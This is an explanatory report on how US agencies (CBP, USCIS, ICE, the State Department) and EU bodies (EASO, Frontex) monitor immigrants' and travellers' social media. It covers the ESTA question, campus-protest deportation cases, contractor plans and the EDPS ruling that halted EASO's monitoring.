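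None of this was in force on 3 December 2026, and CBP had not published the second of the two notices it needs. Milliken had reported in March that the notice might appear within weeks and that the new questions might apply from the middle of the year. In May, Matt Davies, an executive director at CBP, told a travel trade show that the agency was still going through about 2,000 public comments and that he expected nothing before the end of the year. He also described a narrower plan, "not focused on everyone", with "a waterfall approach" in which a traveller's earlier answers would determine how much the form asked about social media.

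CBP got further with its earlier attempt to make the social media question compulsory, publishing the second notice in February 2022. Travellers could still have answered "none". The budget office spent 15 months reviewing the request, and CBP eventually removed the requirement. That precedent may not help opponents much, because the same office approved a similar request from USCIS in February 2026. Van der Velde also found both the label "(Optional)" and the line "Answer to Social Media is required" in the file that supplies the ESTA website's wording. The file doesn't show which appears on the form, so the second line may be left over from 2022 or prepared for later use.

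Senators Edward Markey and Ron Wyden objected to this monitoring in a letter to CBP released by Markey's office (2026). They argued that border officials could punish visitors for disagreeing with the administration, that visitors would censor themselves, and that the government would collect comments Americans had left on a foreign friend's posts. They also complained that DHS had ignored their earlier request for evidence that such monitoring works.

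In a May letter concerned mainly with tourism, released by Senator Rosen's office (2026), six senators called for the plan to be withdrawn. They asked the secretaries of state and homeland security which posts would lead to a refusal, what share of ESTA applicants the government already refuses, and whether officials read private messages or plan to. They also asked the State Department to stop screening visa applicants' accounts, again for the sake of tourism. That request is harder to understand, because the instruction to open profiles does not cover tourist visas.

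The World Travel & Tourism Council, which represents large travel companies, estimated that the plan could cost the United States up to $15.7 billion in visitor spending and 157,000 jobs in 2026. Van der Velde notes that these figures come from the council's "high-impact scenario", which it based on a survey of 4,563 travellers in nine countries. Respondents who said they would stay away may still come for events such as a family wedding, and the council has an interest in a high estimate. In addition, 2026 is nearly over and the policy is not in force. But some loss of visitors is plausible, since people who object to the question can holiday in another country.

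A refused traveller would lose the $40 and have to apply for a visa, because Milliken explains that CBP will refuse a second application unless the person's circumstances have changed. A visa application costs $185, and the wait for an interview can exceed 18 months at some consulates. With a wait that long, a physicist due to speak at a conference in the spring would miss it. She would also have to name her social media accounts on the visa form.

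### Permanent residence, asylum and citizenship

On 11 February 2026, the budget office approved USCIS's proposal to collect applicants' social media identifiers, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS proposes to collect social media identifiers on certain forms*. The approval runs until 28 February 2027 and covers nine forms, including those for citizenship, permanent residence, asylum, refugee status and travel documents. USCIS expects about 3.47 million responses a year.

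None of the nine forms is the ordinary visa application or ESTA, so Identity Project's *OMB gives blanket approval for USCIS social media surveillance* (2026) overstates the approval's scope when it includes people who apply for visas and visa-free entry. The group's objection to the type of approval is better founded. A "generic clearance" spares USCIS from making a separate case for each form. In its reply to the public, USCIS agreed that agencies usually reserve generic clearances for voluntary, undemanding and uncontroversial questions. It used one anyway, arguing that the procedure was just as strict and that the public could follow one set of notices more easily than nine.

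USCIS still had to update the forms after the approval, and had said it would send the budget office a change request for each one, with the updated form attached. Ayoub told Malleck that the starting date was not entirely clear, but he expected the change to take effect immediately.

USCIS's *Generic Clearance for the Collection of Social Media Identifier(s) on Immigration Forms* requires applicants to state whether they "had or used" a social media account in the past five years, how many they had, and the platform and username of each, including deleted accounts. The instructions list 27 platforms, from Facebook and TikTok to Weibo, VK and MySpace, and applicants must add any others they used.

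Ahmad Khalil, the fictional student with the funeral photograph, would have to list his abandoned Facebook account because he still "had" it. Having posted the photograph back in 2016 wouldn't necessarily protect him, because the five-year limit applies to accounts, and an officer who opens the page can scroll back to the earliest post.

The list also includes WhatsApp, although people use it mostly for private messages. USCIS says it will read only public material and won't ask for passwords. But it asks for the phone number or email address behind any account that has no username, and a phone number is one of the best clues for matching a person to other accounts. A WhatsApp entry may therefore be more useful for finding someone's posts elsewhere than for reading anything on WhatsApp.

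USCIS first estimated that the new questions would take about five minutes to answer. After the public complained, it raised the estimate to about 40 minutes on most forms and to more than three hours on the petition that lets immigrants who married Americans keep their residence. The total is 3.2 million hours of applicants' time a year, which the agency values at $147.5 million.

Relatives may have to provide their account names too. Ayoub mentions spouses, parents and young children. USCIS replied that it would ask only family members with direct ties to the application, and acknowledged that some of them would be US citizens. It considers this reasonable because the officer may have to verify, for example, a marriage to an American.

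USCIS says it will not deny an application solely because the applicant left the questions blank, but the missing answers may delay a decision or make it impossible. A false answer is riskier, because anyone who wilfully misrepresents an important fact to get an immigration benefit becomes inadmissible, even if the attempt fails. Forgetting an old account isn't wilful misrepresentation, but the applicant may have to convince an officer that they forgot it.

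### What counts against an applicant

Officers have long looked for fraud, crime and links to terrorism. Since January 2025, officials have also announced three criteria that concern opinions.

The broadest criterion is "hostile attitudes towards our citizens, culture, government, institutions, or founding principles", as Senator Markey's office quotes it. The senators attribute the phrase to DHS, although the *TIME* article they cite is about screening for student visas. Executive Order 14161 uses nearly the same words in its opening section. A student who calls for attacks on Americans is hostile on any reading, but officers may disagree about one who writes that an American war was a crime. One officer may see hostility to the government, and another an ordinary political opinion.

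DHS announced the second criterion, antisemitism, on 9 April 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS to begin screening noncitizens' social media activity for antisemitism* quotes the test: "endorsing, espousing, promoting, or supporting antisemitic terrorism, antisemitic terrorist organizations, or antisemitic activity". *U.S. says it is now monitoring immigrants' social media for antisemitism* (Garsd, 2025) reports that it applies to people seeking permanent residence and to foreigners connected with universities and other educational institutions. Tricia McLaughlin, then a DHS spokeswoman, defended it by saying that no one could "hide behind the First Amendment to advocate for antisemitic violence and terrorism" (ABC News, *DHS to screen social media of visa applicants for 'antisemitic activity'*, 2025).

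Her defence fits the first two parts of the test, which concern terrorism. "Antisemitic activity" is much wider, and an officer has to decide where criticism of Israel ends and antisemitism begins. "Supporting" is also vague, since it could mean a donation, a repost or a like.

The third criterion is anti-Americanism. On 19 August, USCIS issued *Clarifying Discretionary Factors in Certain Immigration Benefit Requests* (2025), which told officers to consider involvement in anti-American or terrorist organisations. The same day, USCIS (2025) announced that it would vet social media for more types of application. Its spokesman, Matthew Tragesser, argued that benefits should not go to "those who despise the country and promote anti-American ideologies", New India Abroad reported.

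These criteria matter because so many immigration decisions are discretionary. In *USCIS to Consider Anti-Americanism, Antisemitism, and Terrorist Activity*, written for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, Jacobs (2025) explains that the law often says USCIS "may" grant a benefit, so an officer can refuse someone who meets every requirement. The new factors count against the applicant in that decision, and the officer decides how much weight to give them.

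The discretionary review also covers applicants who are not asked the new questions. MIT International Students Office's *USCIS Applications Subject to Review of "Anti-Americanism"/"Anti-Semitism" and Other Factors* gives two examples: applications to extend or change a temporary stay, and applications for a work permit. Neither is among the nine forms, so an officer who wanted to check those applicants' posts would have to find their accounts another way.

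USCIS doesn't intend to refuse anyone over social media unless the material is relevant to a legal requirement or a discretionary decision. Officers may consider speech protected by the First Amendment if it raises legitimate concerns about matters such as fraud, security or eligibility. Before refusing an application because of a post, they will generally show it to the applicant and hear an explanation. The agency exempts discretionary decisions abroad from this practice, which probably matters most to refugees.

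USCIS was less willing to limit whom it checks. Commenters asked it to set specific criteria or to require reasonable suspicion before officers search, but it refused both and wrote that its vetting had to be "as broad as possible". Ayoub says officers have also been told to apply the phrase "hateful ideology", and he objects that this and "hostile attitudes" are vague labels for lawful speech. He is right that they are vague, though any test of a person's intentions requires some judgement. If the agencies published examples of posts that do and don't count, officers could judge more consistently and applicants would know what to expect.

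### Software and human readers

In November 2025, USCIS said it "does not use artificial intelligence for social media vetting." It said that trained officers decide each case, use government equipment, and never "friend" or follow an applicant.

Officers can hardly read every account. If an officer spent ten minutes on each of the 3.47 million responses, the work would take about 578,000 hours a year, or more than 300 people working full time. USCIS nevertheless describes the extra time as negligible. That may be because, according to its replies, an officer looks at the accounts when "an initial screening" turns up a concern or something to verify. The agency didn't explain what that screening involves. If it consists of checks against government databases, most of the listed accounts may go unread.

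Boston University's *US Federal Agencies Expand Social Media Screening* tells foreign students and staff that agencies use AI tools to scan social media in all languages. The notice doesn't identify which agency uses which tool, so it is weak evidence against USCIS's denial.

The evidence of automation is better at CBP, which already uses NexisXplore and Babel to analyse posts. If the ESTA question becomes compulsory and some approvals still take minutes, officers can't be reading those travellers' accounts before approval. CBP would have to use software or pick out a smaller group, as Davies's waterfall would.

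The State Department has not named any software in its announcements, and its spokesperson told Reuters only that officers use "a variety of methods". The ICE programme had earlier used software in visa decisions, giving applicants a red or green result for an officer to review.

On 5 December 2025, two weeks after denying that it used AI on social media, USCIS announced a new Vetting Center. The centre uses AI and other technology, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS announces new vetting center*. The AI may work on records other than social media, so this does not necessarily contradict the denial. The centre reviews pending applications and re-examines approved ones, starting with people from countries the president has designated as a concern. The law firm Fredrikson notes that USCIS has also shortened some work permits so that holders face security checks more often.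 The agency warned immigrants that its social media vetting "never stops" in a post on X that Fredrikson quotes elsewhere.

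## How does the United States monitor noncitizens who are already in the country?

Visa officers check applicants' social media accounts before making a decision. Continuous monitoring means checking those accounts again after the person has arrived and started studying or working. ICE tried to buy software for this in 2017 but eventually hired people instead. Since 2025, the best-documented monitoring has been of campus protesters, and people did most of that work too.

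### The Extreme Vetting Initiative

In June 2017 ICE invited technology companies to a briefing on its Extreme Vetting Initiative. It wanted software that would search the internet, including social media, and predict whether a foreigner would become "a positively contributing member of society", would serve the national interest, or intended to commit crimes or terrorism. ICE took these criteria almost word for word from President Trump's January 2017 travel ban. It wanted to use them to assess visa applicants and to keep assessing visitors after they arrived.

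That November, 54 computer scientists and other researchers wrote to DHS opposing the plan. Their main objection was that no software could measure the qualities ICE had named. Such software learns from labelled examples, but nobody had defined a contributing member of society, so developers would have had to substitute something they could count. If they had chosen income, a badly paid care worker would have scored poorly. Terrorism is easier to define, but very few visitors commit it, so the program would have had hardly any examples to learn from and nearly everyone it flagged would have been harmless.

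ICE dropped the machine-learning part of the program in May 2018 because it found no product on the market that could do the job. It kept the monitoring, renamed the program the Visa Lifecycle Vetting Initiative, and planned to pay a contractor more than $100 million to supply about 180 people. They were to send ICE's field offices at least 10,000 leads a year. ICE still wanted some automation to check whether a lead was worth pursuing.

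ICE dropped the plan for a practical reason and never conceded that the researchers were right in principle. Today's language models would analyze the posts far better than anything sold in 2017, but someone would still have to define "contributing member of society." The replacement was also flawed, because a contractor that must deliver 10,000 leads has a reason to submit doubtful ones when it doesn't have enough good ones.

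### Catch and Revoke

The name "Catch and Revoke" comes from a cable that Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent to more than 200 diplomatic posts on 28 February 2025. He told consular officers to use the government's law-enforcement systems to monitor visa holders' conduct, inside or outside the United States, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. The cable became public through a lawsuit in Boston, in which two academic associations accused the government of deporting people for their opinions. After a nine-day trial with 15 witnesses, the judge's ruling, *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025), described how the government had operated.

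In May 2025 the State Department told its posts that visa revocations had risen by 150% compared with the period from 1 March to 15 April 2024. Young doesn't break down the reasons, so arrests and overstays may explain more of the increase than what people wrote.

A week after the cable, the news site Axios used the same name, Catch and Revoke, for a more ambitious effort. Citing senior State Department officials, it reported that the effort included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) cites that report as evidence. The United Auto Workers, which has many members at universities, filed the complaint with two other unions to stop the monitoring. The Boston trial documented a smaller, slower effort in which DHS analysts worked through lists of protesters.

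### Where the names came from

In early March 2025 the leaders of ICE's Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) told its Office of Intelligence to look into campus protesters. Peter Hatch, who ran the office, testified that his analysts were to look for violence or incitement, obstruction, and support for terrorist organisations. The analysts usually study criminal networks. Hatch had held the post since 2019, and nobody had asked him to review protest activity before.

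Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles more than 5,000 people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Hatch had not heard of it until that month. His team took more names from the website of Betar US, a Zionist activist group, and HSI's leaders supplied further lists, some apparently from the office of Tom Homan, the president's border adviser. So private groups did the initial searching for most of the people DHS investigated, using their own standards and for their own purposes. Canary Mission also profiles citizens, and the analysts presumably had to look up many of them to rule them out.

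Hatch's usual staff could not handle 5,000 names quickly. He had no formal deadline but knew that taking months would be unacceptable, so he formed what DHS called a "Tiger Team" with analysts borrowed from units that worked on terrorism, espionage, cybercrime and trade. They searched both public sources, including social media, and nonpublic records, and compiled their findings into "reports of analysis".

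The office normally writes a report on everyone it reviews. This list had too many names, so the analysts wrote reports only on people who had taken part in protests, who made up less than 5% of the list. Hatch estimated that his office wrote 100 to 200 reports on the student protests, out of the 25,000 to 30,000 it produces in a year.

Nobody gave the analysts a definition of supporting a terrorist organisation. Hatch said they collected indicators, such as donations or statements in favour of a terrorist leader, and left others to decide whether these amounted to support. This division of labour is normal in intelligence work, but it depends on someone later making the judgement.

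### From a report to an arrest

Reports then went to Andre Watson, who headed HSI's National Security Division. If his team thought a case deserved it, he signed a letter referring the person to the State Department. He testified that he had never declined to refer a case, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the academics. Any real filtering inside DHS had therefore happened earlier, when analysts chose whom to write about.

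The State Department could act on a referral in two ways. It could revoke a visa, which the law lets a consular officer or the Secretary of State do at any time, at their discretion. John Armstrong, the department's senior consular official, made those decisions. Permanent residents don't depend on a visa, so Rubio had to determine personally that their presence could seriously harm American foreign policy. The government could identify only four earlier uses of that power, all in the 1990s, and none concerned speech inside the United States.

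Once the department had told DHS of its decision, ICE could issue an administrative warrant, which its own officials sign without a judge, and HSI agents made the arrest. This could happen fast. HSI completed its report on Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead the protests at Columbia University, on 6 March 2025. Agents arrested him in the lobby of his apartment building two days later, on the evening of 8 March.

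State Department officials noticed weaknesses in the files. Armstrong warned Rubio that DHS had found no other grounds for deporting Khalil or Yunseo Chung, another permanent resident, and no material support for terrorism by either. Yet officials were publicly accusing the students of supporting terrorism. The Intercept (2026) pointed out the discrepancy when a court unsealed the papers in January 2026.

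The files covered alleged conduct as well as opinions. Chung faced charges of obstruction, disorderly conduct and trespass after a demonstration at Barnard College. Armstrong's memo on Mohsen Mahdawi, a third permanent resident, repeated an accusation that he had told protesters to push a group of pro-Israel students. At trial, Armstrong defended the work by saying that mistakes in vetting could lead to another Boston bombing or September 11. That risk is a serious reason to investigate people, but it also seems to make an independent check more necessary, and it does not explain why he relied solely on DHS's material when he recommended that Rubio act against Khalil, Chung and Mahdawi.

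### From an article to a detention

The case of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish graduate student at Tufts University, shows how little a file could contain. In March 2024, she and several other students published an article in the student newspaper urging Tufts to disclose its investments and sell those with ties to Israel. They cited accusations that Israel was starving and killing Palestinian civilians. Canary Mission later posted a profile describing her as an anti-Israel activist.

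The Tiger Team's report on Öztürk is dated 17 March 2025. The analysts found no criminal history. They attached the Canary Mission profile, the article, and a news story about Tufts Students for Justice in Palestine, which the university had suspended over signs showing weapons and calls for an intifada. The analysts looked for pictures of the signs but found none. Nothing in the news story concerned Öztürk, but a graduate group she belonged to had supported some of the same proposals as the suspended group.

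Four days later, on 21 March, Watson signed the referral letter. He wrote that her activities and associations might create a hostile environment for Jewish students and indicate support for a terrorist organisation. Stuart Wilson, a State Department official, reviewed the file the same day. In his memo to Armstrong, he wrote that DHS had provided no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity, made public statements supporting terrorism, or taken part in the conduct that got the other group suspended. He nevertheless advised that Armstrong could revoke her visa at his discretion, and recommended a "silent" revocation, meaning that the department would not tell her.

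Armstrong approved it that day. He testified that he had thought long and hard, and his notes include the phrase "actions, not words". By actions he meant protesting against Tufts' ties to Israel and associating with groups that did the same. Young believed that these were Armstrong's reasons but found no evidence that Öztürk had done more than criticise Israel and the university in an article and through the group she belonged to.

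On 25 March, eight days after the analysts' report, plain-clothes HSI agents arrested her on a street in Somerville, Massachusetts, and a security camera recorded it. An immigration judge later decided that DHS had not proved she was deportable, and her case ended, as did Mahdawi's.

Anyone could have found the article that led to Öztürk's detention with a search engine. Social media posts mattered more in the case of Badar Khan Suri, an Indian researcher at Georgetown University on an exchange visa. The sources in his file included his own Instagram posts, described there as appearing to be "Pro-Palestinian content", and an Instagram post by someone claiming a connection with the Middle East Forum, an American think tank. HSI concluded from this and similar material that he was spreading propaganda for Hamas. The file also recorded that his wife's father had been a senior Hamas figure. State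 Department staff looked for more public evidence of antisemitic conduct and found none, but Rubio declared him deportable. According to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, an immigration court ruled in November 2025 that he could be deported, in a decision separate from Rubio's.

### Where software came in

People did the important work at almost every step of these cases. Activists compiled most of the names, analysts searched for material and decided what to include, and officials wrote the letters and memos. The analysts certainly used databases and search tools, but Young mentions no AI tool, classifier or risk score in describing how they produced the reports. The Knight First Amendment Institute's published list of the reports, letters and memos for all five people in the case consists of documents that one official wrote for another.

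The evidence that the government uses AI comes from outside the trial. Besides the Axios report, the unions cite an NBC News report from April 2025 that a DHS task force was using tools managed by CBP's targeting and vetting centres to search the posts of about 1.5 million foreign students. Federal spending records reviewed by the unions also show that the State Department, which has been vague publicly about its methods, renewed a ShadowDragon licence for $48,500 in May 2025 and bought Dataminr licences for $2.8 million that September.

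The licences don't show that the department used either tool to find a particular student, and the unions allege only that the government uses "these or other similar" products. In March 2025, Rubio declined to explain how officials identified people because they were still looking for more. An AI-assisted review probably existed in some form, since the department's own officials said it did. Its results are less certain, and Young does not trace any of the five cases to it.

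Some people lost their visas over social media posts, with no sign that the government had used software to find the posts. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was murdered in September 2025, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau asked the public to send him comments by foreigners who made light of the killing. On 14 October the State Department revoked six people's visas and published examples of what they had written.

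In August 2025 the State Department said that all 55 million people with US visas, many of whom live abroad, were subject to "continuous vetting". This could mean anything from an automatic alert when police arrest a visa holder to regular searches of visa holders' social media accounts. The unions cite a USCIS count of 12,502 individual social media checks for anti-American views in the 2025 fiscal year. The two figures aren't directly comparable because USCIS deals with different people, but the gap suggests that officials still read few accounts closely.

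### ICE's plan for two centres

Alongside the campus cases, ICE was planning to use social media in its routine work of finding people to deport. In October 2025 it published draft terms for contractors at two existing centres, titled *Performance Work Statement* (2025). Under the draft, only one of the centres would operate day and night, though news outlets described the plan as a round-the-clock social media surveillance team.

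The National Criminal Analysis and Targeting Center in Williston, Vermont, would have 12 contractors: a programme manager responsible for both sites, a lead analyst and ten other analysts. They would be on call outside normal hours. The Pacific Enforcement Response Center in Santa Ana, California, would have 16, with at least one senior analyst and three others on duty at all times.

The contractors' job would be to find where people live and work, what they drive and whom they know. ICE argued, without giving figures, that earlier methods that left out social media had limited success because the people it was looking for took steps to avoid being found. ICE's list of platforms includes Facebook, TikTok, Reddit and Google+, which closed to the public in 2019. Contractors would combine public posts with data from government databases and commercial ones such as LexisNexis, and they could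 spend up to $1.1 million a year on additional search tools. As with GOST, ICE could ask them to search for a person's relatives, friends and co-workers.

ICE set deadlines mainly according to how dangerous it considered the person.

| Priority | Who it covers | Time to develop a lead | Time for initial deeper research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | National security threats, most-wanted fugitives, people convicted of crimes such as murder or rape, escapees; also high-profile or time-sensitive enforcement actions | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
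| High | People with convictions for violent or aggravated felonies, or for any three felonies; suspects in the gravest crimes; members of criminal organisations | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Normal | People with convictions for a non-violent felony or a violent misdemeanour | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Low | People with a conviction for a non-violent misdemeanour, or no conviction but a significant arrest history | 8 hours | 8 hours |

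None of these categories mentions opinions, and most involve a security threat or a criminal record. As written, the list is much closer to ordinary police work than the Tiger Team's review was. However, a "high profile" enforcement action requires neither a threat nor a record, and it is handled first. ICE also told contractors to expect the priorities to change, and the work covers anyone else who falls within the agency's "law enforcement mission", which could include any deportable person.

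The contractors would produce written leads with addresses, photographs, associates and anything that might affect officers' safety. ICE staff at the centres would check each lead for accuracy before sending it to a field office. Thirty minutes is very little time to confirm that an Instagram account belongs to the right person, especially if the name is common. ICE would also grade the contractor on speed, with 75% of cases on time as the minimum and more than 95% as "exceptional". Each analyst would have to refer at least 35% of the cases assigned in a month, and a finding that the person has died, left the country or gone to prison would count as a referral.

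ICE limited contractors to public sources, government databases and other systems it had approved. They could not get around privacy restrictions, contact the people whose posts they read, or impersonate a real person online.

It is unclear whether the expanded teams ever started work. The copy of the federal notice in SAM Daily (2025) is only a request for information. The draft was visibly unfinished, with the question "what about PACER?" (the federal courts' records system) left in its list of databases. In May 2026 the unions still described the plan as a request for information, and added that ICE had asked companies how they would use AI. None of this shows that ICE awarded a contract, though it may have signed one that the unions did not know about.

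ICE's proposal appears to expand an existing service and give social media a larger role in it. Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, reported that staff in Williston had spent years gathering data to help agents around the country find and deport people. ICE also asked bidders to plan a 60-day handover from "the incumbent contractor", so a company must already have been doing at least part of the work.

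### Posts about ICE

ICE also monitors posts about itself, by citizens and noncitizens alike. The main example is the order it gave Amivero in September 2025. *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'* (Christian Science Monitor, 1 December 2026) came out of the joint investigation with researchers at Berkeley, and *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the findings. The May 2025 terms allow contractors to use face recognition, look for deleted posts and draw up psychological profiles, and require them to file daily reports even when they have found nothing. A DHS privacy assessment from August 2025 confirms that the people whose information they collect will not be told.

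One case in the investigation involved Paigelynn Gonyea, an online content creator in New York. In June 2026, two ICE agents came to the polling site where she was working and gave her a written warning about a post naming the ICE agent who shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. They asked her to delete the post and sign the warning, and she refused. DHS later alleged that she had published the agent's home address, which she denies. She has reportedly not faced charges. The case is an example of what can follow from monitoring, but Maxwell does not explain how ICE found the post, so it is not evidence that Amivero's staff were involved.

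DHS has also used subpoenas to try to learn who runs anonymous accounts that criticise ICE. It can issue an administrative subpoena to a platform without a judge's approval, although the platform or the user may challenge it in court. WPS News' *ICE Social Media Surveillance Raises First Amendment Concerns* (2026) reports that the government faces a lawsuit over its efforts to identify critics.

DHS replies that it investigates threats to its officers and does not conduct mass surveillance. Officers do receive threats, and publishing an officer's home address can endanger their family. But ICE also asked contractors to label posts about the agency by tone, and negative posts are usually complaints rather than threats.

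## How have European authorities monitored refugees, and what did the regulator object to?

The European Asylum Support Office (EASO) used social media to track groups of people on the move, whereas the US agencies searched it for individuals to deport or turn down. EASO tried to leave every name out of its reports. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) still found that the work had no legal basis and ordered EASO to stop.

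### What EASO's staff read and reported

EU agencies keep a written record of each way they use personal data. In its record for this programme, EASO (2019) listed potential asylum seekers, asylum applicants and diaspora communities alongside smugglers, human traffickers and document dealers as the people it was interested in. Staff searched Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter in 12 languages, including Arabic, Pashto, Dari, Tigrinya (spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia) and Edo (spoken in southern Nigeria).

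According to Fanta, in *Data watchdog raps EU asylum body for snooping*, EASO staff used keywords to search groups and channels. The EDPS announced the ban in a letter from its assistant supervisor, *Formal consultation on EASO's social media monitoring reports* (Wiewiórowski, 2019). According to the letter, the keywords were often slang, and staff mostly combined them to narrow the results. Analysts then read the posts themselves. EASO said the analysts translated the posts "directly and mentally into English", so the programme doesn't seem to have depended on a classifier or a risk score.

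EASO sent out the findings in weekly reports, which covered changes in routes, offers from smugglers, and what people were saying about flight, trafficking and European asylum systems. It also wanted to spot false rumours about asylum and warn national authorities. In one sample, EASO reported that 195 Nigerians who had hoped to cross from Libya to Europe had gone home. In another passage, it reported that Arabic speakers had discussed "a European version of Islam".

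EASO sent the reports to ministries and asylum agencies in 28 countries and to ten EU bodies, including the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex. Interpol, the UN's refugee and migration agencies, and an intergovernmental forum on migration also received them. In its own record, EASO put "N/A" under recipients because it held that the reports contained no personal data.

### EASO's defence

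EASO argued that its analysts looked only at public posts and kept nothing about the people who wrote them. The analysts blurred documents such as visas in screenshots and cleared their browser history every week. The agency also told the EDPS that member states were keen for the monitoring to continue.

EASO also argued that people posting about asylum should have expected EU institutions might read their posts, because EU leaders had spoken publicly about combating abuse of the asylum system. This was the weakest part of its defence. Wiewiórowski doubted that such statements had reached people who mostly came from outside the EU, and EASO itself had rated it fairly likely that they were unaware of the monitoring.

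After the ban, EASO told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, for its article *Monitoring being pitched to fight Covid-19 was tested on refugees* (2020), that stopping the work had made it harder for member states to prepare their asylum systems and might harm the safety of migrants. Both effects are plausible, since reception centre staff who expect 500 people can find beds for them, and an early warning about a smuggler's unsafe boats might save lives. But the agency also said its reports had helped to detect migrants on their way to Europe, according to an EUobserver article quoted in Statewatch's *Data watchdog raps EU asylum body for snooping*. That claim tends to support the regulator's worry about how recipients used the reports.

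### The regulator's reasoning

To its credit, EASO prompted the case itself by asking the EDPS for advice in December 2018, soon after appointing its first data protection officer. The monitoring had been under way since 2017 without an assessment of its effects on people's rights. EASO supplied one in June 2019, after two rounds of questions.

The law that applied was Regulation 2018/1725, which governs how EU institutions use personal data, much as the GDPR governs companies and national authorities. Under this regulation, consulting personal data counts as processing it, even if nobody saves a copy, so an analyst who reads a post with the writer's name above it is processing personal data. EASO acknowledged in its record that staff saw names, usernames and locations, and sometimes ages and nationalities. Removing these details from the report protected people's identities from its readers,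 but the regulation still applied to the earlier steps.

The removal of personal data was also incomplete. In June 2019 EASO gave the EDPS a sample report to show how the programme worked, and page 13 contained email addresses and a phone number. The agency had been relying on its data protection officer to check the screenshots. Wiewiórowski replied that this was not the officer's job and that EASO should train the staff who wrote the reports.

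Because the monitoring involved personal data, EASO needed a legal basis for it. An EU body can usually rely on a public task that EU law has given it, so EASO searched its founding regulation, and a draft of the next one, for a provision that covered the monitoring. Wiewiórowski rejected every provision it proposed.

| Provision | What it allowed | Why it did not cover the monitoring |
|---|---|---|
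| Article 2(2) | Operational support for countries whose asylum systems are under pressure | It applied only under conditions set elsewhere in the regulation |
| Article 9(3) | Analysing data on sudden large arrivals and exchanging information quickly with member states and the Commission | EASO's monitoring was permanent, and exchanging information is different from collecting it on social media |
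| Article 11 | Databases of asylum law, and information on how countries process applications | Tracking the sentiment of refugees and smugglers went far beyond this |
| Draft Article 4(2) | Analysis of information from member states, EU bodies, the UN refugee agency and similar organisations | Social media is not an organisation, and the draft was not yet law |

He added that collecting information on smuggling and trafficking fell outside EASO's mandate altogether.

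The EDPS expected a law that provided for the monitoring, whereas DHS relies on its branches' existing missions.

Because EASO had no legal basis for the monitoring, Wiewiórowski didn't have to decide whether it was necessary and proportionate, but he set out what EASO would have to show if it ever obtained one. The sample reports stated that EASO had collected the information solely to analyse "the discourse among these communities", yet governments were using it to manage immigration. EASO couldn't show that it needed the data for that purpose without stating it. It had also rated the necessity of the work at three out of four, one step below "imperative". To write a sentence about Arabic speakers and Islam, its analysts had presumably read posts that revealed individuals' religious beliefs, but they hadn't explained why they needed to.

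He also worried about accuracy. People post rumours and jokes, and the figure of 195 returning Nigerians looked far more exact than a social media post can justify.

He also thought the monitoring was unfair to the people who wrote the posts. Much of what EASO collected came from users trying to help others travel, and EASO turned it into reports that helped governments control that travel. The writers had no practical way to object, because EASO hadn't even put a privacy notice on its website. The EDPS objected even though the posts were public. Srdić and Costa (2022) made the general point in *Workshop on Social Media*, a set of slides for EU data protection officers, that publishing personal data on social media doesn't open it to reuse for every purpose.

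The EDPS imposed a temporary ban, but Wiewiórowski suggested that legislators could add "publicly available sources" to the draft regulation for EASO's successor, along with safeguards for the people monitored. So he did not regard all monitoring of refugees' posts as unlawful, but he wanted legislators to authorise it openly and EASO to tell people about it.

Sources differ on the date of the ban. A note on EASO's record dates it to 30 September 2019. The EDPS published the letter on a web page, *Social media monitoring reports* (2019), which is dated 14 November, and the file name includes 12 November. Most likely the ban began in September and the EDPS released a copy of the letter, without the recipient's name, about six weeks later. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism is probably referring to that release when it says the regulator delivered its assessment in November.

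### How a report without names can hurt people

Wiewiórowski warned of "group discrimination", meaning that conclusions about a group can put its members at risk even if each person's own data are safe. Suppose EASO had reported that Tigrinya speakers on Facebook now preferred a crossing near a certain village, and border police had responded by sending extra patrols, which turned back the next family to arrive. If the mother had never had a Facebook account, EASO would have no data about her that she could ask it to correct or delete.

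The report in that example is accurate, but a mistaken one can also do harm. An analyst may read 30 posts in a public group and conclude that "Nigerians" are planning something, although most Nigerians on the route never post there. Officials may then treat other Nigerians with more suspicion. Wiewiórowski thought the risk of error was high when analysts drew conclusions about whole communities from a limited number of posts. He described these as risks and did not identify anyone a report had harmed.

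Nathaniel Raymond, a lecturer at Yale who studies technology and vulnerable populations, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that "privacy is not the same as group legibility". Data protection law gives rights to identifiable individuals, so it does little to protect someone whose group has become easier for governments to monitor.

EASO sent the same reports to aid agencies and border forces, which might respond to them differently. If a report showed that a crossing was busy, the UN refugee agency might send blankets, while a border force might close the crossing. Sending the reports to fewer organisations would have considerably reduced the danger to refugees, but governments would probably have objected, since they have a legitimate interest in knowing who is approaching their borders.

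### Frontex's tender

In September 2019, the month of the ban, Frontex invited companies to bid for a similar service. It offered up to €400,000 for lists of keywords, searches of platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, and a monthly report with "predictive intelligence" on irregular migration. Chelioudakis (2026) writes in *Beyond the Border* that the tender covered civil society organisations and diaspora communities as well as migrants and smugglers. It could therefore have included an aid group that posted advice for people at sea.

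Privacy International, a London campaign group, challenged Frontex to identify its legal basis and show that it had assessed the risks. Frontex cancelled the tender. Chelioudakis dates the cancellation to November 2019, while the Bureau dates it to early 2020. Privacy International, quoted in Statewatch's *#PrivacyWins*, says it came less than a month after the tender was published, which fits the earlier date better.

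Campaigners treated this as a victory for data protection law. Frontex instead told the Bureau that new European border rules had come into force and that it might modify the tender to suit them. Both explanations may be partly true, since the EDPS had just stopped Frontex's sister agency, which gave Frontex good reason to check its own legal position.

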